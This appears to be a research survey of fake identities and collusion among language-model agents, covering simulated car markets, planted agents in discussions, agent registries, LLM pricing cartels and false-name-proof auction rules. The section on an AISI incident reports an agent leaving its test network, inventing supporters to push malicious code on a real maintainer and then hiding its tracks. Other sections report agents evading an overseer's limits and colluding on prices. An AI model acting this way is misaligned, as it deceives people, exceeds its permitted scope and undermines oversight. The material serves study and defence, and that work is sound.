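Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, simulated a used-car market in which language models play twelve sellers and twelve buyers for 50 rounds. Each car is in poor, fair, good or mint condition, and only the seller knows which. Each round, a buyer sees up to five randomly chosen listings and may bid on one. A listing shows a description, a price and the seller's reputation. After a purchase, the buyer can upvote or downvote the seller based on how well the description matched the car. A seller's reputation is the share of upvotes among the last ten votes it received.

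One principal runs 3, 6 or 9 of the twelve sellers. All of its cars are poor, but it advertises them as better and gives its identities different writing styles so that the listings don't look alike. A poor car is worth $5,000 to a buyer, so someone who pays $45,000 for one advertised as mint loses $40,000. New identities start with a reputation of 0.8. In the simplest form of whitewashing, the principal discards an identity when its reputation drops below 0.3 and opens a new one.

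The buyers (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4) were fairly good at avoiding fake sellers. These sellers received less than 5% of the market's revenue when they were three of the twelve sellers, and 10% to 17% when they were nine of the twelve.

Buyers avoided the fraud partly by buying less. The number of bids fell from about 10 per round with three fake sellers to 6 with nine. Distrust probably explains only some of this drop, because the market always has twelve sellers, so nine fake ones leave three honest ones. If each seller offers one car, a buyer who sees five of the twelve finds no honest listing about 16% of the time.

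Buyers also made poor use of reputation scores. Honest sellers kept almost perfect scores, while fake sellers' scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. A buyer who refused every seller below 0.7 would have avoided many of the fake sellers, but not those the principal had just created.

Karten and colleagues then tried a more sceptical prompt, with the usual price range for each condition, a warning that some sellers lie, and instructions to weigh the description against the seller's reputation and the buyer's own past purchases. With six fake sellers and Gemini as the buyer, this cut the fake sellers' share of revenue by roughly 30% without reducing trade much. Buyers, who had been losing heavily, came close to breaking even.

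Training helped less. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, trained as one of the twelve buyers while the number of fake sellers rose from three to about seven. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, but it varied between 87% and 95% during training, so the four-point gain could be chance. The result is still a little more impressive than the four points suggest, because the additional fake sellers made the market harder.

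Karten and colleagues built the attack into the simulation, so they tested how buyers cope with a dishonest principal, not whether a model would choose to become one. They ran each setting only three times, which is too few to show much about differences between the buyers. The attacker is also crude, because all its names cheat on every sale, whereas the agent in Gatta and colleagues' model builds a good reputation before exploiting it.

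### Planted agents in a discussion

The car buyers could use reputations and past purchases, but an agent in a discussion may have little to go on except what the other participants write. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question, such as where Jan van de Cappelle was born, for 16 rounds. In some runs, one or three of the ten kept arguing for the same wrong answer, in this case Orchies instead of Amsterdam. The researchers did not warn the honest agents, and after each round they also asked each of them the question privately.

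The experiment used six models and 143 questions, chosen so that a model would almost never give the wrong answer unprompted. Without an attacker, 0.6% of the honest agents ended up with the wrong answer. With one attacker, 44.8% did, and with three, 60.5% did.

The damage was mostly invisible in the chat. With three attackers, honest agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. When the researchers asked for the agents' own view, 86% of the false answers stayed the same, so the agents weren't just summarising the discussion.

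Honest agents then spread the claim themselves. In a given round, an honest agent that had not yet switched had a 9% chance of switching if no other honest agent had, and a 66% chance if five or more had. About 80% of the eventual damage was done by the fourth round, so a moderator who removed the attackers after that would probably have been too late.

If the ten agents had voted at the end according to their private answers, the false answer would have received an average of about 5.0 votes with one attacker and 7.2 with three. Nearly all of the increase would have come from the two additional attackers' own votes rather than from persuading more honest agents. The average number of honest agents who held the false answer rose only from 4.0 to 4.2, because there were seven honest agents instead of nine.

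Three attackers also write three times as many messages as one. Huang and colleagues did not test a single attacker who posts that often, so they can't separate the effect of apparent agreement from that of repetition. A smaller comparison is weak evidence that repetition alone does little. When one attacker talked to one honest agent, and so wrote half the messages, 45.6% of the honest agents ended up with the false answer. In groups of ten, on the same questions, 39.3% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. But a two-agent chat has no other honest agents who might correct the claim or pass it on.

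The attack's effect varied widely by model. Two of the six models each initially answered 85% of one question set correctly. With three attackers, one model ended up wrong on 25% of the questions it had initially answered correctly, and the other model on 80%. All ten agents in a run used the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a group of different models would resist the attackers better.

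### Reviews in a registry of agents

In both experiments the researchers supplied the attackers and knew who they were. In a live market, an investigator has to infer from public traces which names belong together.

The largest such investigation concerns ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard that gives each agent a lasting token for customers' feedback. It went live on January 29, 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined its use on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to May 13. The system includes a list of agents, in which each entry can link to a file that describes the agent and where to reach it, and a store of feedback. A third part, meant for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running.

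By May, the list contained 173,473 agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3% of the entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that named at least one service.

The registry rejects feedback from an agent's own owner or operator. Anyone else can rate any agent, even if they have never dealt with it, so owners can praise their own agents from a second account. On each chain, at least 98.7% of the feedback cited no payment or completed task. On Base, 6.2% of reviewers had made any payment of the kind that agents there use.

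A fake review costs only the transaction fee, which had a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. One or two fake reviews can be enough to raise an agent's average rating to 90 out of 100. For example, if an agent has four ratings that average 85, two fake ratings of 100 raise the average to 90. The median agent rated on this kind of scale needed only one extra rating of 100 to reach 90.

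The registry does not enforce the rating scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. The standard includes a warning against averaging everyone's feedback and is designed for users to select reviewers they trust, but the services meant to help them do this did not exist yet.

The amounts at stake were also small. The median agent on Base with payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace had received $0.70, though that is still about 259 times the cost of a review.

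### Tracing reviewers to a common funder

A new blockchain account needs the chain's own currency to pay fees, and the public ledger records where its first coins came from. To look for Sybils, Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers whose first funds came from the same account, directly or through another reviewer, and treated each group as a coordinated campaign. They also linked groups on different chains when the same account had funded reviewers in each.

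| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

These figures depend on the assumption that a common funder means a common principal, which isn't always true. A cryptocurrency exchange pays many unrelated customers from the same few accounts, so two strangers who bought their first coins there could look like one person. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders but don't describe excluding exchanges.

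Platforms that register agents on behalf of their users could cause the same mistake. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 agent tokens to separate addresses. If a platform like this also paid its users' first fees, the test would treat all those users as one campaign.

The reviewers' behaviour makes it unlikely that such mistakes explain most of the result. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews, about three-quarters of the chain's total. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those accounts did nothing afterwards. The operator paid them through a smart contract, so the funding test as described would have missed them. About 41% of the rated agents on Base had no link to a registration file, so a customer could not have learned from the registry what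 these agents did or how to reach them.

Even where one principal controls a group, its aim may not be to deceive. The 20 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain gave a score of 70 in nearly three-quarters of their reviews. Among agents on that chain that had both flagged and other feedback, the flagged reviews lowered the typical score by about 9 points, which would be an odd way to promote an agent. These reviews could have come from an automated rating service, or from someone trying to hurt rivals. Flagged reviews on Ethereum look much more like promotion, since they raised scores by a median of 11 points, and by almost 16 for agents that had a valid file and offered a service.

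An honest rating service with 20 accounts would still mislead anyone who took them for 20 customers, and the harm to a scheme that counts reviewers is the same whether or not the service is honest. The percentages could overstate or understate fraud, because the test can flag unrelated users who fund their accounts from the same exchange and miss an attacker who funds each account from a different source.

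### Counting owners on Moltbook

*Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that Moltbook, a social network for agents, had 1.5 million agents belonging to about 17,000 owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Wiz found the platform's database open to anyone at the end of January 2026. A simple program could register agents without limit, and nothing checked whether an "agent" was really an AI.

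Wiz attributed the missing safeguards to how new the field is. Reid and colleagues regard the ratio as some evidence of fabricated identities, but it is weak evidence, because having many agents is not an attack. A Sybil attack requires a rule or an audience that treats the names as independent, and a principal who gains from the mistake. An owner whose 88 agents each write about a different hobby deceives nobody, but if those agents all vote for one post, they mislead everyone who takes its score for the opinion of 88 parties. Moltbook has votes and a points system, so owners there have something to gain from such voting.

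An average also doesn't show how the agents are distributed among people. A few people who each had a very large number of agents could produce the same average even if nearly everyone else had only one.

Two studies from February 2026 looked for traces of common control instead. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) searched for names in series, such as MoltBot_1, MoltBot_2 and MoltBot_3, and found that 31% of 22,020 agents belonged to one. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) used four signs: identical posts under different names, posting at the same times, numbered names, and agents replying to their own posts. Of 27,270 agents, 13.7% showed at least one sign. The last sign is doubtful, since an agent that answers itself isn't using a second name. The clearest case involved 136 names that posted the same message 2,411 times to create units of a cryptocurrency token. They evidently had a common purpose,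 but they weren't trying to sway other agents.

*Form Without Function* (2026) came to the opposite conclusion, that Moltbook had no bot farms. It matched agents to their owners' accounts on X, formerly Twitter, and found 106,916 accounts, of which 99.99% had exactly one agent. The conclusion doesn't follow, because one person can have many X accounts, just as one person can have many agents. The median owner account had no followers, and 98.8% still had the default profile picture. In the sample of 18,651 owner accounts in *The Moltbook Illusion*, about 7% had handles in a pattern typical of automatic registration.

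The studies also cover different agents at different times, which may explain part of the disagreement. Wiz counted every registration in the database, and many of those agents may never have been linked to an owner's X account. Nobody has established how many independent people were behind Moltbook's agents.

*When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who got around Moltbook's agent verification to run large spam campaigns, some of which carried hidden instructions for other agents. It also points out that an agent's owner writes the files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules. Bad behaviour by an agent on Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that the behaviour came from the model itself.

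### A model that invented supporters

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported the clearest case of a model creating fake identities on its own initiative. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine hacking test in July 2026 in which agents had to solve a security challenge inside a simulated network. One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, went outside the network and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project.

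Such projects rely on a human maintainer to approve changes. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept its code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The fake accounts were a Sybil attack on the informal rule that a proposal deserves more trust if several people support it. The attack failed because the maintainer judged the code instead of counting its supporters. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

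The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In several runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But some agents also overstepped when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

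The episode was also rare. Seven models made 122 attempts, and agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of them. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. Most of the 19 separate actions AISI counted were part of a single line of activity by one agent. The test therefore shows that a current model can come up with this tactic unprompted, but it gives no useful estimate of how often one would.

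According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six internet services and got past four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Websites can no longer count on these puzzles to ensure that each account belongs to a different person.

In another part of the incident, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. Several agents were then using the same name, so an outsider could have overcounted or undercounted the participants.

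AISI could not tell when the agent realised it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed everything was part of the test. The evidence AISI had analysed by the time of the report was mixed. This matters because an agent that thought the maintainer was part of the test might behave differently towards someone it knew was real. AISI had no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests.

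## Collusion among language-model agents in markets

All the fake sellers in the simulated used-car market worked for one principal. Researchers have also looked for rings among language models that set prices or trade for different principals. They often find high prices, but a high price alone is poor evidence of a ring.

Suppose two firms use agents to price similar products. Each firm would charge $1.47 if they competed and $1.93 if they acted as a single monopolist, but both now charge $1.81. Each agent may have misjudged the market, in which case it would charge the same whatever its rival did. The agents may have coordinated, through messages or by following each other's prices. Or they may have a cartel that enforces its price, in which each agent would answer a cut with cuts of its own, and only this enforcement makes cheating unprofitable.

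Language-model agents readily set prices above the competitive level in experiments. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no way to communicate except through prices. Prices rose above the competitive level. A prompt that stressed long-term profit brought the firms close to a monopolist's profit, while one that mentioned the extra sales from lower prices had a weaker effect. GPT-5.2 later gave similar results. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the profit-focused prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% above the monopoly price. A warning in the prompt reduced the excess over the competitive price. Charging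 the agents for expected legal damages removed most of it, and adding a randomised competitor lowered prices further. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly found that an external enforcement system reduced collusion among firms that chose quantities instead of prices, while a ban in the prompt did not.

### Sellers who can talk to each other

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied a setting closer to a bidding ring, because sellers could message one another. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post prices. Five sellers with a cost of $80 per lot of metal faced five buyers who valued a lot at $100, and each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The market paired the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each pair traded at the average of the two if the bid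 at least matched the asking price. Agrawal and colleagues took $90 as the competitive price. All agents in the main experiments ran GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025.

The prompt did not suggest using the messages to collude. A second model read the sellers' private reasoning and rated how much they tried to coordinate. When sellers could message each other, the ratings were higher, and asking prices became more similar and stayed above $90. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds.

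| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate number of trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The last column gives a rough estimate of the number of trades, out of a possible 150, by dividing total profit by the average margin over $80. It suggests that sellers who talked sold less because they held out for higher prices. They also seem to have earned less than sellers who couldn't talk, though the ranges of uncertainty overlap for both price and profit.

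An overseer agent read the sellers' messages, and the prompt warned sellers that colluders would lose their licence. If the overseer gave its highest collusion score, the market limited every seller to five characters per message. Some sellers kept signalling with a single character, such as a downward arrow, but coordination and prices still fell.

The pressure came from a message in the CEO's name, which threatened to decommission an agent that didn't keep healthy margins. Prices jumped to about $96, and oversight then made almost no difference. But the same message told each seller that management tracked the average price of its completed trades. That gives a seller a reason to hold out for a high price without coordinating with the others, and Agrawal and colleagues mention this possibility.

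The choice of model mattered less. Average prices were $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers, $88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and $89.37 with a mixture, and the ranges again overlapped.

There is also a problem with the $90 benchmark. Cahyono (2026) points out in *Sticky Collusion* that no seller in this market gains by undercutting. With five buyers, five sellers and one lot each, everyone can trade at any price between $80 and $100, so a seller who is already trading only earns less by lowering its price. Competition therefore doesn't pull the price towards $90, and a price of $96 doesn't show that the sellers suppressed competition.

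The agents' messages are better evidence of coordination than the prices, and some are blatant. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a sealed-bid market with three buyers, three sellers and an optional chat. Over eight rounds, sellers proposed minimum prices and took turns winning the best trade. A judge model rated how illegal each agent's conduct was on a ten-point scale. Grok 4 scored at least seven in 75% of its games, and Grok 3 Beta did so in 19%. These scores don't measure what anyone lost. Some of the highest also went to a seller and a buyer who had agreed on a price between themselves, which is closer to private bargaining than to a bidding ring.

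Bidders may not need to communicate to collude. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* studied language models in repeated Dutch auctions, where each model decided when to accept a payout offered by a platform. Small groups obtained more than the competitive payout without communicating, but the bidders went back to competing as their number grew.

### Testing reactions to a price cut

Testing whether a high price is enforced requires a firm to undercut it. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a running market, including the agents' notes and the random draws still to come, and forced one of the two firms in the copy to cut its price by 10% for a single period. For example, if both firms charge $1.81, the cut lowers one firm's price to $1.63. If its rival matches the cut, the rival charges $1.63 in the next period of the copy but still charges $1.81 in the original, and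 the difference is its reaction to the cut.

Even a firm that cares only about this period's profit lowers its price when a competitor does, in this market by 29% to 44% of the competitor's cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a high price as enforced only if a price cut draws a stronger reaction than that and leaves the firm that made it worse off.

Of nine pricing agents that worked from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut, matching the 10% cut in full. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

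Most of the other agents' high prices came from crude rules of thumb. Tran and Yu showed this by multiplying every amount of money by ten, as if the market had switched currency, which should make no difference to a real cartel. Qwen3-8B went from charging far above the monopoly price to charging about that price. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B set its prices so high that it earned 13% of the competitive profit, though a measure based on price alone would rank it as the most successful cartel in the study.

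The agents' text was also a poor guide to their behavior. Several open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

A finding by Tran and Yu weakens part of the case that Fish and colleagues made for punishment. Fish and colleagues had found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent that was told to care only about the current period and so had no reason to punish its rival. Fish and colleagues also found that prices rose when they added worries about price wars to their agents' notes. That result stands, but it doesn't show that a rival would actually start a price war.

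Tran and Yu then trained small models by reinforcement learning, which rewards profitable choices. During training, one rival copied the agent's last price, and another kept undercutting the agent unless a price war deterred it. After training, they paired each agent with a copy of itself.

| Model and training rival | Pairs | Pairs with high prices | Pairs that enforced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, rival copies its last price | 3 | 3 | 0 |
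| Qwen3-0.6B, rival undercuts | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| The same, with another training algorithm | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Larger Qwen3 models and Llama-3.2-1B, rival undercuts | 9 | 4 | 3 |

Agents enforced 10 of the 17 apparent cartels in these four groups. The agents in the first row had learned to avoid undercutting as if it would be punished, but they had not learned to punish it, so a cheater could have undercut them and kept the gain. The agents in the second row had learned to match price cuts. Prices and profits were almost identical in the two cases.

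Even the enforced cartels were fragile. In the second group, price cuts of up to 5% remained profitable even though the rival matched them, but cuts of 20% lost money. In two of the nine pairs, the copies undercut each other into a price war. Agents that trained only against copies of themselves didn't collude. They learned a fixed markup close to the competitive one and ignored their rival.

Researchers disagree about how much such a test proves. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that Q-learners, which are much simpler than language models, kept prices high by punishing price cuts temporarily, then gradually returning to cooperation. Tran and Yu's result is consistent with this, since the rival cut its price by 1.3 times as much as the cheater had, and the cheater lost money. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*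 (2026) questions this reading. It cites evidence that Q-learners also start price wars after a rival raises its price, which makes no sense as a punishment for cheating. The language models that learned to match price cuts also followed price rises. The motive hardly matters to customers if undercutting reliably loses money, but a test with one brief cut can't show that every way of cheating would lose money.

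### What survives a lost reward or a new partner

Cahyono asked whether collusion lasts once its cause is gone. In the main experiment, which is not a market, two agents each assess a piece of code and then accept or reject the other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received the complete record of its partner's work, but the messages are far too short to carry that record, so the rules always require rejection. Accepting usually earns a higher reward, because the reward depends on whether the work was correct. Cahyono counts a round as collusive if both agents accept.

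After a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued it under different conditions, with 15 histories per model.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues: both accept | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped: both accept | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops and one agent is new: old agent accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
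| Reward stops and one agent is new: new agent accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops and both lose their memory: both accept | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the reward continued, an experienced agent's new partner soon joined in the collusion. Within five rounds, collusion had formed again in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. When both agents were new, it formed in 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs and 4 of 15 Gemini runs. DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five rounds, whether or not one agent was experienced. Expelling one offender would therefore achieve little while the incentive remains.

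It is less clear that a bidding ring would persist in the same way. These agents were working around a rule that would have made them reject all work, and Cahyono regards the start of their collusion as a reasonable adaptation. When the full record could get through, experienced pairs accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of faulty work. Members of a ring would also be expected to cover for each other, but in a smaller test, GPT-6-Luna agents told an auditor the truth all 60 times when asked whether the record had arrived, although the answer lost their partner points.

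Cahyono tried two markets with GPT-6-Luna, and neither produced a usable result. In the pricing game of Fish and colleagues, replacing one firm ended the collusive prices in most periods, but only because new agents started above the monopoly price. In the double auction of Agrawal and colleagues, prices did not move for ten rounds, whatever Cahyono changed. Even sellers that had lost their memory read the public record of trades and offered to sell at the last price.

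### Rings with payments and contracts

No published experiment appears to have put language models in a sealed-bid auction with side payments or binding contracts, which a ring of strangers would depend on. Fish and colleagues report that their pricing results carry over to first-price auctions, but those auctions included neither tool. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) queries each bidder separately, so the bidders cannot make a deal. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents lowered their bids together over ten rounds after a prompt told them to signal cooperation with low bids and punish a partner who exploited them.

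Experiments with people suggest that bidders collude much more effectively when they can pay one another. Agranov and Yariv (2017), in *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, let bidders talk before one-off sealed-bid auctions, and prices fell only a little. When bidders could also pay one another, more than 70% of the auctions ended near the minimum price, even though nothing bound them to pay. Tests in which models can only chat may therefore understate how much they would collude if they could also make payments.

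An informal deal between models would probably be unreliable. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that models broke contracts written in ordinary language when doing so benefited them. But in the games of Tewolde and colleagues, binding contracts secured most of the gains from cooperation. A smart contract, which is enforced automatically, could plausibly do the same for a bidding ring, so its members would not have to learn to punish cheats. The comparison is imperfect because cooperation in those games harmed no outsider. A model might refuse a contract that it recognised as bid rigging, though the chat experiments give little reason to count on that.

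### From laboratory markets to deployed agents

There is good evidence that the experimenters produced these results through their prompts and market designs. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full history of both firms' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that received a summary of their own profits and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 periods moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. In another part of *Agent Bazaar*, sellers undercut one another to the point of ruin.

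The objection rules out any general estimate of how often language models collude. Particular deployments could still be at risk, since they have prompts and designs too. It is not unusual for a company to tell its pricing agent to protect margins and to show it every competitor's price, and the company may not know that a rival has done the same.

Real markets also contain a mixture of models, which may reduce collusion somewhat. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) cites an experiment by Keppo and colleagues in which collusion raised prices by 22% among similar agents and by 7% to 10% among different ones. But according to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixing models did not reliably disrupt collusion in the quantity-setting markets.

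Nobody has yet documented such a ring outside the laboratory. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, reviewed the research on trading agents and found no study that recorded coordination between firms in a live market. This is only mildly reassuring, because supervisors would need records from several firms at once to detect such coordination.

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* also shows that colluding bidders in first-price auctions can each look normal when examined alone. Suppose two bidders each bid 4 half of the time and 8 half of the time. If they choose independently, the higher bid is 8 in three auctions out of four, and the seller receives 7 on average. If they always choose the same amount, the seller receives 6 on average. Each bidder's distribution of bids is the same in both cases, so an auctioneer has to compare the bidders with one another,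 which requires knowing which accounts belong to whom.

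## Allocation and pricing rules that resist false names and collusion

A designer who cannot tell who owns which accounts can still change the rules so that extra names or secret deals bring no gain. Such rules exist for rewards, auctions and fees, and all of them have drawbacks.

### Rewards that shrink with headcount

Suppose a scheme pays each of *n* identities the same share *s*(*n*), and identities are free. As in a Sybil commitment game, two names must not earn more than one would have, so every newcomer must at least halve the share:

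*s*(*n* + 1) ≤ *s*(*n*)/2.

A lone participant can receive at most the whole reward *R*, so *s*(*n*) is at most *R*/2ⁿ⁻¹, and all the participants together receive at most

*nR*/2ⁿ⁻¹.

In *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, Mazorra and Della Penna prove that a rule which pays each of n participants 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the reward is Sybil-proof, and that no Sybil-proof rule of this kind pays more. Together, two participants receive the whole reward, three receive 75% of it, five receive 31%, and ten receive just under 2%. If the prize is indivisible, the rule can instead give each participant a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of winning it, so with ten participants nobody receives it 98% of the time.

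The rule has two other weaknesses. When names are free, a malicious principal can add a second one and halve everyone else's payment without reducing its own total. The rule also rewards merging. Ten participants who sign up separately receive about 0.2% of the reward each, but if they sent only one representative, that person could collect all of it and share it with the others.

Much less of the reward is wasted if the participants know how many of them there are. In one of Mazorra and Della Penna's examples, participants lock up money under one or more names to earn a share of a reward of 10. The rule could pay each name the amount locked up under it if the total is at most 10, and pay nothing otherwise. Splitting a deposit among several names gains nothing because only the total matters, and the participants can collect the full 10. But there is also an equilibrium where everyone locks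 up 10 and nobody receives anything. Mazorra and Della Penna construct other rules that avoid this and pay out nearly the whole reward, but participants in an open scheme rarely know how many of them there are.

Buyers face a similar problem when they hire a team. Suppose Xenia will deliver a parcel for 4 and her only rival asks 10. Under VCG, the buyer pays Xenia 10, the most she could have asked and still won. But Xenia can pretend that the route has two legs, run by two firms that ask 2 each. Each firm could have asked up to 8 and still won, so the buyer pays each of them 8, or 16 in total.

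Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team*, remove this incentive by doubling a team's total bid once for each member after the first, then comparing the result with other bids. Xenia's two firms would then receive 3 each. They could raise this to 5 each by bidding zero, but the total would be 10, which she would also get under her own name.

The penalty also applies to real teams. If one firm asks 10 and a team of five would do the job for 11, the rule multiplies the team's bid by 16. The single firm could have won with any bid up to 176, so the buyer must pay it 176. Iwasaki and colleagues prove that the overpayment can grow in proportion to 2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of potential team members, and that every false-name-proof rule has a worst case of this order. Their second rule lets the buyer set a maximum payment in advance, at the risk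 of hiring nobody.

### Auctions that resist false names

The simplest false-name-proof auction of several items sells them all as one bundle, for the price of the second-highest bid. A bidder therefore has nothing separate to win with a second name. According to Guo and Conitzer, this works even if bidders can withdraw. But if ten bidders each want a different item and value it at 1, one of them gets all ten, for a total value of 1 instead of 10.

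The Leveled Division Set protocol, by Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, sometimes divides the items. Guo and Conitzer describe a version for three items, A, B and C, with a reserve price of 1 each:

1. If at least two bidders value the three items together at 3 or more, the auctioneer sells them as one bundle in a second-price auction.
2. If nobody does, the auctioneer adds a dummy bidder who values each item at 1. The dummy can keep everything, or the auctioneer can divide the items into two parts, either A and B together with C separate, or A separate with B and C together. The two parts go to different bidders, one of whom may be the dummy. The auctioneer picks the option with the highest total bid and charges VCG prices, calculated over these options alone. Whatever the dummy wins stays unsold.
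3. If exactly one bidder values all three items at 3 or more, only that bidder can win. The bidder chooses between buying everything for 3 and taking the result of step 2.

Suppose Omar bids 2.20 for A and B together, and Petra bids 1.30 for A. If Omar wins, the dummy keeps C and the total is 3.20. If Petra wins, the dummy keeps B and C and the total is 3.30. The second total is higher, so Petra wins. She pays 1.20, the difference between the total without her (3.20) and what the others get with her (2).

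A bidder gains nothing by winning both parts under two names. The dummy keeps the price at 1 or more per item, so the two names would pay at least 3 in total, and a bidder who values everything at 3 or more could have bought it for 3 under one name. The attacker who beat a rival's bid of 7 for a pair by bidding 7 under each of two names would also fail here. The rival and both false names would count as valuing the whole set at 7, so the auctioneer would sell it as one bundle for 7.

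The protocol loses value when more than two people should win. If three bidders each want a different item and value it at 2.50, at most two of them can win, for a total of 5 instead of 7.50. The protocol also fails if bidders can withdraw. Petra could bid 2.90 for B and C under a second name and then abandon that name, which would lower her price for A from 1.20 to 1.

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no false-name-proof auction of several items is efficient, meaning that the items always go to the bidders who value them most. The attack on VCG shows why. An efficient auction must give the pair to the two names that bid 7 each, even if either one lowers its bid almost to zero. For honest bidding to be a dominant strategy, a winner can't pay more than the lowest bid that would have won, so each name pays almost nothing. The same bidder using one name would have to outbid the rival and pay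 7, so two names are cheaper than one and the auction isn't false-name-proof.

Such an auction can guarantee at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the possible value for *m* items if it does not use chance, treats all bidders and all items alike, never pays bidders, and lets anyone win any combination for a high enough price. It must also meet the mild technical condition mentioned earlier, that a bidder who wins everything still does so if the seller adds an item nobody else wants. Guo and Conitzer mention an auction that reaches this limit, but it is false-name-proof only if each bidder wants one fixed combination. When bidders may withdraw, the limit falls to 1/*m*, which selling everything as one bundle reaches. These limits are for the worst case, and an auction can do much better on ordinary bids.

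Guo and Conitzer's proposal sets a separate price for each item and bidder, equal to the most that the item could add to any other bidder's total value. Extra names can only raise these prices. If each bidder's values for the items add up, the result is the same as under VCG. But in an auction of two items, two bidders might each want both items or nothing, and value the pair at 10 and 7. The first then faces a price of 7 per item and the second 10 per item, so neither buys.

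A seller could also hold a separate first-price or second-price auction for each item. Gafni and Tennenholtz cite research showing that such auctions achieve at least a constant fraction of the possible value if the distributions of bidders' values are common knowledge and no bidder values items more together than apart. The second condition excludes the bidders who make false names most profitable in VCG.

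### Paying per unit of stake or work

A rule can base rewards on a resource that is hard to copy, such as computing power or stake (money a participant locks up), rather than on names. If rewards are proportional to this resource, participants don't change their total reward by splitting the resource across several names or merging it under one.

Chen and colleagues prove that only the proportional rule, which pays miners in proportion to their computing power, resists both false names and collusion while paying out the whole reward and treating all miners alike. Suppose the network has *m* units of computing power, each in its own account. The accounts are identical, so each must receive 1/*m* of the reward. Then suppose one miner with *h* units replaces *h* of these accounts. If the rule paid this miner more than *h*/*m*, the *h* small miners would have gained by pooling their power. If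 it paid less, the large miner would gain by splitting into *h* accounts. The payment must therefore be *h*/*m*, and repeating the argument for one miner after another covers every distribution of power.

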